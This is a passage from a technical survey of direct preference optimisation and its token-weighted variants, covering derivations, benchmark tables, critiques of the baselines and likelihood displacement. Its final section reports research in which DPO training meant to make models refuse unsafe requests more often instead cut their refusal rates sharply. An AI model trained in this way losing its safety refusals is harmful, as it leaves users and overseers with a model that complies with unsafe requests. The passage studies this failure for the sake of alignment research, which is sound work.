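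In TBPO-A, copying the label to every token also exaggerates small differences. If a reward gap of 2 is spread evenly over 100 tokens, the gap at each position is 0.02, and each chosen token should win 50.5% of the time. But if many judges label the pair, copying their labels makes the chosen response's token win 88% of the comparisons at every position. A policy that fits these labels learns a gap of 2 for each token instead of for the whole response.

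Unequal lengths also cause problems. If the chosen solution has 100 tokens and the rejected one makes its only error at token 150, the loss does not include the error. A single extra word also misaligns every token after it. In "The answer is 80" and "So the answer is 24", taking each word as a token, the correct number is paired with "is" and the wrong number is left out. DPO avoids these problems because it compares sums over whole responses.

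According to the TBPO paper, the method does not simply copy the label to each token, because every comparison depends on the prefixes and $w_t$ corrects for their differences. The paper also describes the method as a surrogate and does not claim that improving local decisions is always sufficient. The weight does correct for unequal prefixes, but it cannot realign the tokens or make a mistaken token a good choice.

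### TBPO's results

The experiments used Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, each trained on a version of UltraFeedback. The table gives the average score on six standard benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, and a separate score for GSM8K, the mathematics benchmark among the six. BPO is the sequence-level Bregman method. The row with $w_t = 1$ gives results without the correction for different prefixes.

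| Method | Mistral: average | Mistral: GSM8K | Llama 3: average | Llama 3: GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 55.6 | 18.5 | 63.8 | 68.7 |
| DPO | 59.3 | 34.9 | 66.2 | 74.2 |
| BPO | 58.3 | 32.9 | 65.7 | 73.2 |
| TDPO | 58.4 | 28.7 | 67.9 | 75.1 |
| TBPO, $w_t = 1$ | – | – | 68.4 | 76.2 |
| TBPO-Q | 61.0 | 39.3 | 70.4 | 78.9 |
| TBPO-A | 60.7 | 39.0 | 70.5 | 79.2 |

TBPO-Q leads DPO by 1.7 and 4.1 points, more than the sampling error of roughly 0.7 points for the difference between two averages. On Llama 3, about half of the gain remains without the prefix correction. BPO scores below DPO, so the Bregman loss alone does not explain TBPO's lead. The developers suggest that pressure on individual tokens helps a model set up a problem correctly. The near-constant gradient weight may also contribute, since it makes TBPO train harder than DPO on pairs already in the right order.

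When the developers swapped the labels of 10% of the pairs, the Llama averages fell to 67.5 and 67.6, slightly below TDPO's score on clean labels. They did not retrain the other methods on the noisy data.

Two language models compared the Llama answers to 200 prompts from Anthropic's dialogue data with the dataset's chosen responses. TBPO won 95–98% of the comparisons, TDPO 90–91% and DPO 86–88%. The supervised model also won 87–91%, so the dataset's responses were easy to beat. On MT-Bench, TBPO-Q's win rate was 73–77% against DPO and 66–68% against TDPO. TBPO-Q's answers to the dialogue prompts were shorter than those of the other methods, so a preference for long answers can't explain its lead on those prompts. On 100 UltraFeedback prompts, TBPO also had the best combination of three diversity measures, while TDPO's samples were repetitive in much the same way as DPO's.

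All these results come from TBPO's developers, who ran DPO and TDPO at $\beta = 0.1$. DPO worked best at much lower values in the UltraFeedback tuning experiments described earlier. TBPO also used 0.1, but the coefficient has a different effect in a loss that averages over tokens. A comparison with a tuned DPO baseline would show how much of the gain comes from modelling preferences between tokens. TBPO-A took 41% longer to train than DPO, and TBPO-Q took 54% longer.

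## Weighting and selecting tokens

DPO, TDPO and TBPO treat all positions in a response alike. Another group of methods gives tokens unequal weights, because a rejected response is rarely wrong throughout. These methods multiply each token's log-ratio by a weight before summing:

$$h_w = \sum_{t=1}^{|y_w|} w_t^{+} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{w,t} \mid s_{w,t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{w,t} \mid s_{w,t})} - \sum_{t=1}^{|y_l|} w_t^{-} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{l,t} \mid s_{l,t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{l,t} \mid s_{l,t})}.$$

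Here $w_t^{+}$ and $w_t^{-}$ are the weights in the chosen and rejected responses. The loss is usually $-\log \sigma(\beta h_w)$, which is DPO's loss when every weight is 1. Weights of 0 and 1 select some tokens and drop the rest. The trainer treats the weights as constants, so each token's part of the gradient is multiplied by its weight.

The methods differ mainly in where the weights come from, which is usually a contrast between two models, the model's own attention, or its gradients. A stronger model can also supply them. In *2D-DPO*, Li, He and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o score every sentence for five qualities, such as correctness and clarity. Their method beat DPO by about one point on Arena-Hard with both Qwen2-7B and Llama-3-8B, a difference within the benchmark's margin of error.

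### One wrong fact

Suppose a prompt asks when people first landed on the Moon. The chosen response is "Apollo 11 landed on the Moon in 1969 during the month of July", and the rejected response is the same except that the year is 1979. If each word counts as one token, the responses share their first seven tokens, differ in the year, and share their last five tokens. The table gives possible log-ratios partway through training and each part's contribution to $h_w$ under three weightings.

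| Part | Chosen log-ratio | Rejected log-ratio | All weights 1 | Year 4, other tokens 0.75 | Chosen tokens 1, rejected year 0.7, other rejected tokens 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | −0.7 | −0.7 | 0 | 0 | −0.49 |
| Year | 0.5 | −2.0 | 2.5 | 10.0 | 1.90 |
| Ending | −0.3 | −1.5 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.15 |
| Total | −0.5 | −4.2 | 3.7 | 10.9 | 1.56 |

With $\beta = 0.1$, the margins are 0.37, 1.09 and 0.16. With equal weights, about a third of the difference comes from the ending, which has the same words in both responses but follows a different year. Giving the year a weight of 4 in both responses raises the year's share of the difference from 68% to 92%. It also cuts the pair's gradient weight from 0.41 to 0.25, so the pair loses influence sooner.

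When the two responses have different weights, the shared opening no longer cancels. Each shared token contributes $(w_t^{+} - w_t^{-})$ times its log-ratio, and this net weight is 0.7 in the last column. If training raised the log-probability of each opening token by 0.1, $h_w$ would rise by 0.49, even though the policy would have learned nothing about the year. Anything the policy learns about the opening therefore comes from the difference in weights. This could help if the weights are based on a sound judgement about those tokens, but otherwise it adds noise.

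### When the partition terms still cancel

DPO's token-level derivation still works with unequal weights if the weight at each position depends only on the text before it. The corresponding RLHF objective charges $\beta w(s_t)$ instead of $\beta$ for moving away from the reference model at that position, and its optimal policy satisfies

$$\beta\, w(s_t) \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} = r(s_t, a_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t).$$

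The soft values telescope as before. If the weight also depends on the token $a_t$, the right-hand side gains an extra term, $\beta(\bar w(s_t) - w(s_t, a_t))$, where $\bar w$ is the average weight under the optimal policy. These terms do not generally cancel. If the weight depends on the label or on the other response in the pair, the loss cannot be derived from a single KL penalty.

A weight that declines with position in the same way for every response meets the condition, but none of the five methods described next does. Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this for their method in *GAW-PO* and call the weighted loss a surrogate.

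The formula also shows that a larger weight $w$, like a larger $\beta$, has opposite effects early and late in training. A larger weight gives the token a larger share of each update. But at the optimum the token's log-ratio is its advantage divided by $\beta w$, so a heavily weighted token ends up closer to the reference model. The larger updates may matter more in a short training run, which may never reach the optimum.

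### Weights from two contrasting models

Token-level importance sampling DPO (TIS-DPO; Liu, Bai and colleagues, ICLR 2025) is based on the idea that every token in an ideal preference dataset would have the same expected reward. In real data the expected reward varies between tokens, so the method uses importance weights, a standard correction for samples drawn from the wrong distribution.

To estimate the weights, a developer needs one model that favours good responses and another that favours bad ones. The developer can obtain the pair by prompting, or by training one model with DPO on the recorded labels and another on reversed labels. The logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities for a token measures how good the token is. TIS-DPO limits this value to between −0.5 and 1.5. Before normalisation, a chosen token's weight is the exponential of the limited value, which ranges from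 0.61 to 4.5, and a rejected token's weight is the exponential of its negative, which ranges from 0.22 to 1.65. In the Moon example, if the good model gives "1979" half the probability that the bad model does, the rejected year receives the maximum weight of 1.65.

TIS-DPO uses these weights in TDPO's objective, where a forward KL term replaces each prefix's partition function. But the weighted advantages no longer add up to a response's total reward, so the justification depends on how accurately the contrast between the models measures token reward. That contrast comes from the same response-level labels that DPO uses. If judges favour long answers or bulleted lists, the two models will differ on the tokens that produce them, and the weights will emphasise length and formatting.

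### Selecting tokens with a small scorer

Selective preference optimisation (SePO) uses a similar contrast to decide which tokens to keep. In *Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024) motivate the method with token rewards that GPT-4 assigned to 1,000 examples, in which 36% of the tokens in chosen instruction-following responses accounted for 80% of the reward.

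One method fine-tunes a small model, typically with about 1 billion parameters, and then trains it with DPO. It scores each token by the log-ratio of the token's probability under the small model after DPO to its probability before. It keeps the highest-scoring 30% of tokens in the chosen response and the lowest-scoring 30% in the rejected one. The larger policy then trains on only these tokens, with a loss that compares their average log-probabilities and uses no reference model. The policy still has to process the other tokens as context, so selection saves little computation in its pass through a response.

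The final loss is not derived from a KL-regularised objective, so there is no partition function to remove. Yang and colleagues argue theoretically that a scorer trained on a random subset underestimates the reward on average. Their proof assumes that policies trained on random subsets average out to the policy trained on all the data. Representative subsets do not guarantee this, because the policy DPO trains is not a linear function of its data.

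The selection rule can treat the same token differently in each response. If the small model scores "landed" highly, SePO may keep it in the chosen response and drop it from the rejected one. Training then makes the word more likely, even though both responses contain it. The rule can also leave out the end-of-sequence token. Yang and colleagues suggest that this helps prevent overlong answers, because the policy does not have to fit the length of every training response.

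### TGDPO's missing constant

*TGDPO* keeps all the tokens and varies their weights. A completed DPO run supplies token rewards, $\hat r_t = \beta \log(\pi_{\text{DPO}}/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. A new run then uses the weights

$$w_t^{+} = 1 + \alpha \hat r_t, \qquad w_t^{-} = 1 - \alpha \hat r_t,$$

where $\alpha$ is small enough to keep them positive. A good token in the chosen response gets a larger weight, and a good token in the rejected response gets a smaller one. A shared token has a net weight of $2\alpha \hat r_t$, so training pushes it in the direction in which the earlier DPO run moved it.

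The derivation in *TGDPO*, like TDPO's, produces a partition function at every prefix, and the weighted difference of these functions adds a constant $\delta$ to each pair's margin. *TGDPO* justifies removing $\delta$ with a theorem. Because $\delta$ does not depend on the policy and the logistic function is increasing, removing $\delta$ does not change which of two policies gives a pair the higher preference probability.

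That is true of one pair with one label, but training averages the loss over many comparisons, where the size of each margin matters. Suppose 75% of judges prefer the first of two responses and $\delta = 1$ in its favour. The full margin should be 1.1, so the policy should supply only 0.1 with $\delta$ in the loss, but all 1.1 without it. Park's length penalty also adds a constant to each pair's margin, and works because such constants change the trained policy. The theorem therefore does not show that TGDPO's loss has the same optimum as the preference model it was derived from.

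The weights also differ little from 1 under the published formula. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and a scorer trained at $\beta = 0.01$, a token in the chosen response that DPO has made 20 times as likely gets a weight of only 1.015. On Llama-3-8B, replacing a DPO scorer that had an AlpacaEval 2 win rate of 41.7% with one that had 34.8% barely affected the results. The TGDPO policy reached 43.9% with the stronger scorer and 42.8% with the weaker one. *TGDPO* presents this as robustness, but one would also expect it if the weights had little influence.

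When the developers trained until the loss stopped falling, DPO's win rate dropped from 41.7% to 30.7% and SimPO's from 39.8% to 4.6%, while TGDPO's stayed at 43.9%. Weights so close to 1 seem unlikely to explain this difference, so other training settings may have contributed.

### Weights from the model's attention

In *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) take the weights from the reference model's attention, the internal numbers that set how strongly each token draws on earlier ones. Their method, AttentionPO, shows the model both responses without saying which was preferred, and asks whether A or B is better. Each response token's weight is the attention it receives, in the last layer, from the position that gives the verdict, averaged over the attention heads and over both orders of the responses.

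Language models tend to give the first token of a text a great deal of attention regardless of its meaning. Huang and colleagues therefore reset the first token's weight to the average, then scale the weights in each response so that their mean is 1. A long response still has more total weight than a short one, as in DPO. If the two responses in a pair begin with the same tokens, those tokens can receive different weights in each response, so their contributions may not cancel.

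Huang and colleagues start from a KL penalty with weighted log-ratios. They define a weighted version of the policy, $\tilde\pi$, and repeat DPO's steps, after which a single $\beta \log Z(x)$ appears to cancel. However, the responses in the objective come from $\pi$, not $\tilde\pi$, so the expression is not a KL divergence and the formula does not give the objective's optimum. They concede this and instead bound the total variation distance, which cannot exceed 1, between their solution and the true optimum.

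The bound is weak at realistic settings. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, chosen responses average 357 tokens and their heaviest tokens have weights of about 33. If both policies generate responses of that length, the bound falls below 1 only when no token's log-ratio exceeds about 0.00002, which would mean training had hardly changed the model.

It is unclear what the attention weights measure. The tokens with the highest average weights include "Yes", "No", "True" and "Neutral", but this may not mean that the judge model attends most to the answer itself. The weights sum to 1 within each response, so a word in a one-word answer ranks high whatever the model attends to. Attention from the first layer worked better than attention from the middle layers, which is surprising if the weights reflect how the model evaluates a response, because the first layer has barely begun to combine information across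 the text. Huang and colleagues do not assume that attention is interpretable.

### Weights from gradients

GAW-PO leaves every chosen token's weight at 1 and reduces the weights of rejected tokens. It aims to avoid penalising a rejected token when doing so would also make the chosen response less likely. Gradients can measure this effect, which occurs when the rejected token's gradient points in the same direction as the chosen response's.

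Computing a separate gradient for every token over all 7 billion parameters would be too expensive. Dutulescu and colleagues therefore attach an adapter with about 160 million parameters to the frozen supervised model and compute the gradients there. They add up the gradients of the chosen tokens, scaling up those of tokens the model already predicts confidently, so that a few surprising words do not dominate the direction. They also average these directions over the dataset. Each rejected token's score $s_t$ is the larger of its dot products with the pair's own direction and the dataset's average direction. The weight is

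$$w_t^{-} = \sigma\!\left(-\frac{s_t}{\max_{t'} |s_{t'}|}\right).$$

They compute the weights once, remove the adapter and train the whole model.

The fraction inside the logistic function lies between −1 and 1, so every weight falls between 0.27 and 0.73. The most harmful token therefore gets at most 73% of DPO's penalty. The last column of the Moon example, which has weights in this range, shows that GAW-PO has the side effect of raising the probability of every token in a shared opening.

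In three published examples, the same token has different weights in different uses. A code fence has a high weight where the prompt asked for only the data, and a low weight in another response where no such instruction applied. The weights in these examples seem to reflect more than surface style. However, a dot product also depends on the size of the gradients. A token that the model predicts with near certainty has a tiny gradient, so its weight is close to 0.5 whether the token is right or wrong.

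### Position, confidence and noisy labels

Other methods use simpler signals. D²PO (Shao and colleagues, 2025) gives earlier tokens more weight than later ones. ConfPO (2025) selects tokens where the policy's confidence is low. *PORT* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) addresses wrong labels, which robust DPO handles at the level of whole responses.

| Method | Source of the weight | Does a shared opening cancel? | Main risk |
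|---|---|---|---|
| Position decay (D²PO) | The token's position | Yes | An important error may come late |
| ConfPO | The policy's probability for the token | Only if both copies are selected | Rare wording may look important |
| PORT | The gap between the probability ranks of the two tokens at a position | Yes, since both tokens share one weight | An extra word misaligns later tokens |

PORT ranks token log-probabilities within a batch, which requires no extra model or backward pass. Zhu and colleagues derive an ideal weight that falls exponentially with the product of the probability that the label is wrong and the size of the token's gradient. The ranks stand in for this product because the probability is unknown and the gradients take a lot of computation. In their noise model, a flipped label reverses the whole pair, so all tokens in the pair have the same probability of a wrong label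 and differ only in gradient size. They prove that small adjustments to the weights reduce the bias from wrong labels if a condition is met. For one type of noise, it is met when the labels are less certain than the model's predictions.

### Gains over DPO

The table gives each method's gain over DPO in percentage points. AlpacaEval figures are length-controlled except for TGDPO's, which are raw win rates. The TIS-DPO figure comes from Dutulescu and colleagues, who trained both TIS-DPO and GAW-PO on about 209,000 pairs. Their 11 benchmarks cover mathematics, reasoning, code and question answering.

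| Method | Models | Gain over DPO | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIS-DPO | Olmo 3 7B | 0.3 on the average of 11 benchmarks | Two extra DPO runs, then scoring |
| SePO | Five Pythia and Llama models, 1.1B to 13B | AlpacaEval 2: 1.4 to 6.6; Arena-Hard: 0.6 to 2.0 | Training a small scorer, then scoring |
| TGDPO | Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 2 2B | AlpacaEval 2: 1.7 to 6.2; Arena-Hard: 2.2 to 4.3 | One full DPO run, then scoring |
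| AttentionPO | Two versions of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B | AlpacaEval: −1.3 to 11.8; Arena-Hard: −1.9 to 11.2 | Two forward passes per pair |
| GAW-PO | Olmo 3 7B | 1.0 on the average of 11 benchmarks | About 1.5 training runs |

AttentionPO has the largest gains and one of the better baselines, since Huang and colleagues used DPO models that SimPO's developers had already tuned. But the gains are uneven. The instruction-tuned Llama improved by 11.8 points on AlpacaEval but fell by 1.9 on Arena-Hard, while the supervised Llama improved by 11.2 points on Arena-Hard but fell by 1.3 on AlpacaEval. Length probably accounts for part of the supervised model's improvement, because its Arena-Hard answers were about a quarter longer than DPO's, and on AlpacaEval its raw win rate rose while its length-controlled win rate fell.

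TGDPO was compared with a DPO baseline that had some tuning. In one Llama set-up, lowering $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.01 raised DPO's AlpacaEval win rate by 6.9 points, about three times the further gain from TGDPO.

In their main comparison, Dutulescu and colleagues trained DPO at $\beta = 0.1$ and a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-6}$, but trained GAW-PO at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$. GAW-PO's one-point gain may therefore be partly due to the higher learning rate. When both methods used $10^{-5}$, they performed similarly at large values of $\beta$. DPO did best at about 0.02 and collapsed at lower values, while GAW-PO kept improving as $\beta$ fell. At $\beta = 0.002$, GAW-PO averaged 47.8, 5.8 points above its score at 0.1 and higher than DPO at any $\beta$ tested. This is better evidence for GAW-PO than the main comparison, although the learning rate was five times DPO's usual rate for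 this model, which may have hastened DPO's collapse.

Gains reported by a method's developers don't always carry over to other experiments. TI-DPO weights tokens by gradient size and by a fixed curve over positions. In Huang and colleagues' tests on the supervised Llama, it reached a length-controlled win rate of 9.9%, compared with 9.2% for the model before preference training and 22.9% for DPO. In the Olmo comparison, TI-DPO scored 40.9 and DPO scored 41.0.

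### Does it matter which tokens get the weight?

A weighted loss can beat DPO for reasons unrelated to the choice of tokens, such as a weaker penalty on rejected responses. Replacing the weights with uniform or random ones tests for this. The main experiments on SePO, TGDPO and AttentionPO don't include this control, though some of their results provide relevant evidence.

Poor token selection evidently does harm in SePO, but good selection may add little to training on nearly all the tokens. With a 70-million-parameter scorer, Pythia-6.9B's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose only from 5.0% to about 5.7%, while a 1.4-billion-parameter scorer raised it to about 14.8%. With Llama-2-7B, the win rate was 14.8% when SePO kept half the tokens and stayed around 14.7% as it kept more. DPO scored 7.8% and SimPO 13.6% on the same model, so most of SePO's lead over DPO there probably comes from its loss,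 which, like SimPO's, is length-normalised and uses no reference model.

Huang and colleagues trained the instruction-tuned Llama with AttentionPO, using attention weights from the weaker supervised version. The length-controlled win rate fell from 60.8% to 48.5%, about the same as DPO's 49.0%. The source of the weights therefore matters, but this result does not show whether the better weights mark important content or some aspect of style.

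Dutulescu and colleagues compared GAW-PO with controls that gave rejected tokens uniform or random weights, at $\beta = 0.002$. GAW-PO's average score was 47.8. The score was 45.7 when every rejected token had GAW-PO's average weight of 0.489, and 44.5 when each weight was drawn at random between 0 and 1. DPO had lost almost all its performance at this setting, so uniform weights restore most of the stability. Using uniform weights is equivalent to multiplying DPO's log-ratio difference by 0.489 and adding 0.511 times the chosen response's log-ratio. This added term directly rewards raising the chosen response's probability.

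The remaining two points are evidence that the choice of tokens matters, but more than half of that gap comes from one coding benchmark, HumanEval+, where GAW-PO scored 75.4 and uniform weights scored 62.4. Without HumanEval+, GAW-PO leads uniform weights by 1.0 point. A variant of GAW-PO that compares gradients with two average directions instead of one scored 63.0 on HumanEval+, so gradient-based weights don't reliably produce the higher score.

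The random weights are also more widely spread than GAW-PO's, which stay between 0.27 and 0.73, and the extra spread could itself hurt training. Dutulescu and colleagues did not try shuffling each response's own weights among its tokens, which would keep the spread the same and change only which tokens receive which weights.

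## Why chosen responses can lose probability

DPO training often makes the chosen responses less likely, as in the earlier worked example. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this likelihood displacement and defines it as a fall in the average log-probability of a dataset's chosen responses while training lowers the preference loss. It is often harmless, but sometimes the lost probability goes to responses far worse than the chosen one.

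### Why the loss allows it

Because the DPO loss depends only on the log-ratio difference $h_\theta$, it can fall while both responses lose probability. Suppose a policy gives the chosen response 60%, the rejected one 30% and all other responses 10%. If training changes these to 30%, 3% and 67%, the chosen response goes from twice as likely as the rejected one to ten times as likely. The loss falls, but the policy now produces other responses 67% of the time, and no judge compared those with either of the two.

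This is still puzzling, because DPO's gradient contains a term that raises the chosen response. The reason is that both responses share the network's parameters. Write $g_w$ and $g_l$ for the gradients of the two log-probabilities. A small step of size $\eta$ on a single pair changes them by approximately

$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_w) = \eta\beta\,\sigma(-\beta h_\theta)\big(\|g_w\|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l\big), \qquad \Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_l) = \eta\beta\,\sigma(-\beta h_\theta)\big(g_w \cdot g_l - \|g_l\|^2\big).$$

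The difference between the two changes is proportional to $\|g_w - g_l\|^2$, which is never negative, so a small enough step never narrows the margin. But the chosen response loses probability whenever the overlap $g_w \cdot g_l / \|g_w\|^2$ exceeds 1, because pushing the rejected response down then lowers the chosen response's probability by more than the update directly raises it. This requires the two gradients to point in similar directions and the rejected response's gradient to be larger.

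### Harmless and harmful falls

Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. For example, moving probability from "Yes" to "yes" is benign, but moving it from "No" to "Yes" is catastrophic because it reverses the model's answer.

Under RLHF's own objective, a chosen response should sometimes lose probability, because it can be better than its rival and still have a low reward. At the optimum, a response's log-ratio is $r/\beta - \log Z(x)$, which is negative if its reward is below $\beta \log Z(x)$. In the earlier three-response example with $\beta = 0.1$, that threshold is 0.077. Response A has a reward of 0, so its probability should fall from 60% to 28%, even if the dataset contains only comparisons in which A beat something worse. Developers therefore can't use the log-probability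 of chosen responses alone to tell whether training is going wrong.

### The argument from KL divergence

*From r to Q* (Rafailov et al.) argues that DPO can be expected to lower likelihoods. The average log-ratio under the reference model is the negative of the forward KL divergence, an identity that also appears in TDPO's derivation. Both quantities are zero before training, when the trained model is identical to the reference model. Once the models differ, the KL divergence is positive, so the average implicit reward of the reference model's samples must be negative.

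The average log-ratio under the reference model can fall even when a particular chosen response gains probability. In the three-response example, the average drops to −0.27, yet B's log-ratio rises to 0.23 and C's to 1.23. If the dataset contained only comparisons in which C was chosen over A, the chosen response would gain probability.

Rafailov and colleagues acknowledge that the identity constrains only the average. They then consider the common practice of fine-tuning the reference model on the chosen responses, so that chosen responses resemble its samples. If $p_w$ is the distribution of chosen responses, their average log-ratio is

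$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_w}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = \mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_w \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) - \mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_w \,\|\, \pi_\theta).$$

If the reference model matches $p_w$ exactly, the first term is zero and the average has to fall. A real fine-tuned model matches $p_w$ only roughly, so the first term is positive and limits how far the average for chosen responses can rise.

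Their experiment on Reddit summaries fits the argument. With supervised fine-tuning before DPO, the implicit rewards of chosen and rejected responses both declined. Without it, the average reward showed little trend and the rewards of chosen responses stayed above zero. However, the gradient formula predicts the same pattern, because fine-tuning makes the model confident about the chosen tokens, which tends to shrink $g_w$ and so increase the overlap. Razin and colleagues found displacement in base models without supervised fine-tuning, so fine-tuning can contribute to displacement but is not necessary for it.

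### When a gradient step raises a response

In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) prove a result that seems to rule out displacement. A gradient step raises a response's probability if the response won a larger share of its recorded comparisons than the policy's implicit reward predicts, and lowers it if the response won a smaller share. For example, a response that won six of its ten comparisons would lose probability if the implicit reward predicted that it would win 75% of them.

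In most preference datasets, each chosen response appears in only one comparison, which it wins. Its recorded win share is 100%, higher than any prediction, so the theorem implies that it should always gain probability. In an experiment with a single pair, one training step did raise the probability of the chosen response and lower that of the rejected one. It also raised the probability of a response similar in meaning to the chosen one. But when Kim and colleagues took a step on a full dataset, many chosen responses lost probability.

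They attribute this partly to semantic correlation, meaning that an update for one response also changes the probabilities of similar responses. The theorem omits such effects. Its formula for the change in a response's log-ratio contains the square of that response's own gradient but no products with the gradients of other responses. In the single-pair formula above, this amounts to dropping $g_w \cdot g_l$, so the chosen response's probability can only rise. The theorem therefore describes the direction in which the labels push each response, but it does not capture displacement, which comes from the omitted products.

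### One prompt and one token

Earlier researchers attributed displacement to limited model capacity, multiple training examples, or long responses. Razin and colleagues removed the last two factors by using a single prompt with a one-token answer in each DPO run. Each prompt stated an opinion and asked whether the model agreed. Before DPO, they fine-tuned each model on the preferred tokens. The table gives the chosen token's probability before DPO and after its largest fall during training, averaged over ten prompts.

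| Model | Chosen over rejected | Before | After largest fall | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 | 0.27 | Variants of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 | 0.01 | A variant of "no"; "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 | 0.77 | Variants of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 | 0.44 | Variants of "no"; "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 | 0.03 | Variants of "yes" |
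| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 | 0.39 | Variants of "sure"; "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

The largest fall in the table, for Llama-3-8B with "Yes" over "No", is harmless because probability moved among "Yes", "yes" and the same words after a space, which the model treats as different tokens. The fall is harmful when the chosen and rejected tokens mean nearly the same thing. For example, training a model to say "No" rather than "Never" made it more likely to say "Yes". IPO gave similar results, so bounding the margin does not prevent the problem.

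Chosen responses can lose probability because of how a language model scores tokens. The network turns the text so far into a vector, called the hidden embedding, and each token has its own vector, called the unembedding. A token's logit is the inner product of the two. DPO pushes the hidden embedding in the direction of the chosen token's unembedding minus the rejected token's.

In a simplified example, each unembedding has a single coordinate that runs from negative to positive meaning, with "Never" at −2, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at 1. If "No" is preferred to "Never", the difference between them is +1, so DPO pushes the hidden embedding towards the positive end. A push of one unit lowers the logit of "Never" by 2 and that of "No" by 1, and raises that of "Yes" by 1. "No" gains 1 on "Never", as intended, but "Yes" gains 2 on "No". Training also adjusts the unembeddings, which raises the logit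 of "No" directly, so the net change in the probability of "No" depends on which effect is larger.

Razin and colleagues prove the general version for an idealised model in which every hidden embedding is a free parameter. The chosen token's probability falls faster when its unembedding has a larger inner product with the rejected token's. It also falls faster when the unembeddings of other likely tokens point in the direction of the chosen token's unembedding minus the rejected token's.

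### Similar hidden representations and the CHES score

For longer responses, the hidden embeddings at different positions also matter. Let $H_w$ be the sum of the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts each token of the chosen response, and $H_l$ the same for the rejected one. Razin and colleagues define the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score as

$$\mathrm{CHES} = H_w \cdot H_l - \|H_w\|^2.$$

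The score has the same form as the condition on gradients, but uses summed embeddings instead of gradients. The exact theorem gives each pair of positions its own coefficient between −2 and 2. These coefficients are mostly positive in real models, and the score replaces them all with 1. A developer can compute the score with one forward pass over the dataset.

To test the score, Razin and colleagues used it to rank the preference pairs in UltraFeedback, then took 512 pairs around each of five percentiles. They ran DPO on each group separately with three models. The probability of the chosen responses fell more in groups with higher scores and rose in the lowest-scoring groups. Two other measures of similarity, edit distance and the inner product of the final hidden embeddings, did not predict the fall.

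Length accounts for part of what CHES measures. For Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, more than 99% of inner products between hidden embeddings are positive, so a long rejected response adds many positive terms. If every embedding were the same unit vector, a 50-token chosen response and a 100-token rejected one would score $5{,}000 - 2{,}500 = 2{,}500$. Swapping the labels would give $5{,}000 - 10{,}000 = -5{,}000$. High-scoring pairs did tend to have longer rejected responses. The main comparison does not include the difference in length as a separate predictor, so it is unclear how much the embeddings add beyond length.

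### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland proposed a different mechanism at ICLR 2025, which Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, restate and extend. It concerns what happens when training pushes down a token that is already unlikely. In a softmax classifier with fixed features, lowering the log-probability of token $l$ changes the logits by an amount proportional to

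$$p - e_l,$$

where $p$ is the vector of current probabilities and $e_l$ is 1 for the rejected token and 0 elsewhere. Every other logit rises in proportion to its token's current probability, so the most likely token gains most.

| Token | Before | After one step of size 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 79% |
| B | 25% | 18% |
| C | 4% | 2.3% |
| Rejected | 1% | 0.2% |

The rejected token could lose at most one percentage point, but A gained nine, mostly from B. If B were the start of a good answer, training would have made it less likely even though no label marked it as bad. Repeated steps concentrate the distribution further on whatever was already most likely.

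Squeezing cannot explain the one-token experiments. When both tokens follow the same text, DPO also raises the chosen one, which changes the logits in proportion to $e_w - p$. Adding this to the change from lowering the rejected token gives $e_w - e_l$, which cancels the term that causes squeezing. With fixed features, the chosen token would then always gain probability, so the falls that Razin and colleagues observed must come from changes in the hidden embeddings. Squeezing can occur after two responses diverge, because DPO then lowers the rejected tokens without raising chosen tokens in the same context. This affects the chosen response indirectly, through shared parameters.

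The two mechanisms also predict that the lost probability will go to different places. Squeezing moves it to the response the model already favours, while embedding geometry moves it in the direction that separates the chosen response from the rejected one. When a model is trained to prefer "No" to "Never", embedding geometry explains why the probability goes to "Yes".

### Refusal training that reduced refusals

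The most consequential evidence concerns safety. Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most unsafe requests, to refuse more often. Each model wrote two responses to every unsafe prompt in SORRY-Bench, and a judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not. Refusals were preferred to non-refusals, and a reward model ranked the two responses when they had the same label.

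| Model | Refusal rate before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-IT | 80.5% | 54.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% |

These rates are for the training prompts, and held-out prompts showed similar drops. A trade-off between helpfulness and safety cannot explain the result, because nothing in the data rewarded helpfulness. The responses were also sampled from the models themselves, so using on-policy data did not prevent displacement.

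For more than 70% of prompts, both responses were refusals. Training on such a pair makes the model prefer one refusal to another, which resembles "No over Never". Training on these pairs alone reduced refusals about as much as training on the full dataset. Training only on pairs where neither response refused had a similar effect, but this is weaker evidence because refusing is never the preferred response in those pairs.

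The experiment is an extreme case, as developers seldom train on a dataset of mostly near-identical refusals. But the same situation can arise when a model samples its own training pairs for a task it already does fairly well. Razin and colleagues take DPO's successful use in general instruction following as a sign that displacement is often benign there.

### Remedies that change the loss
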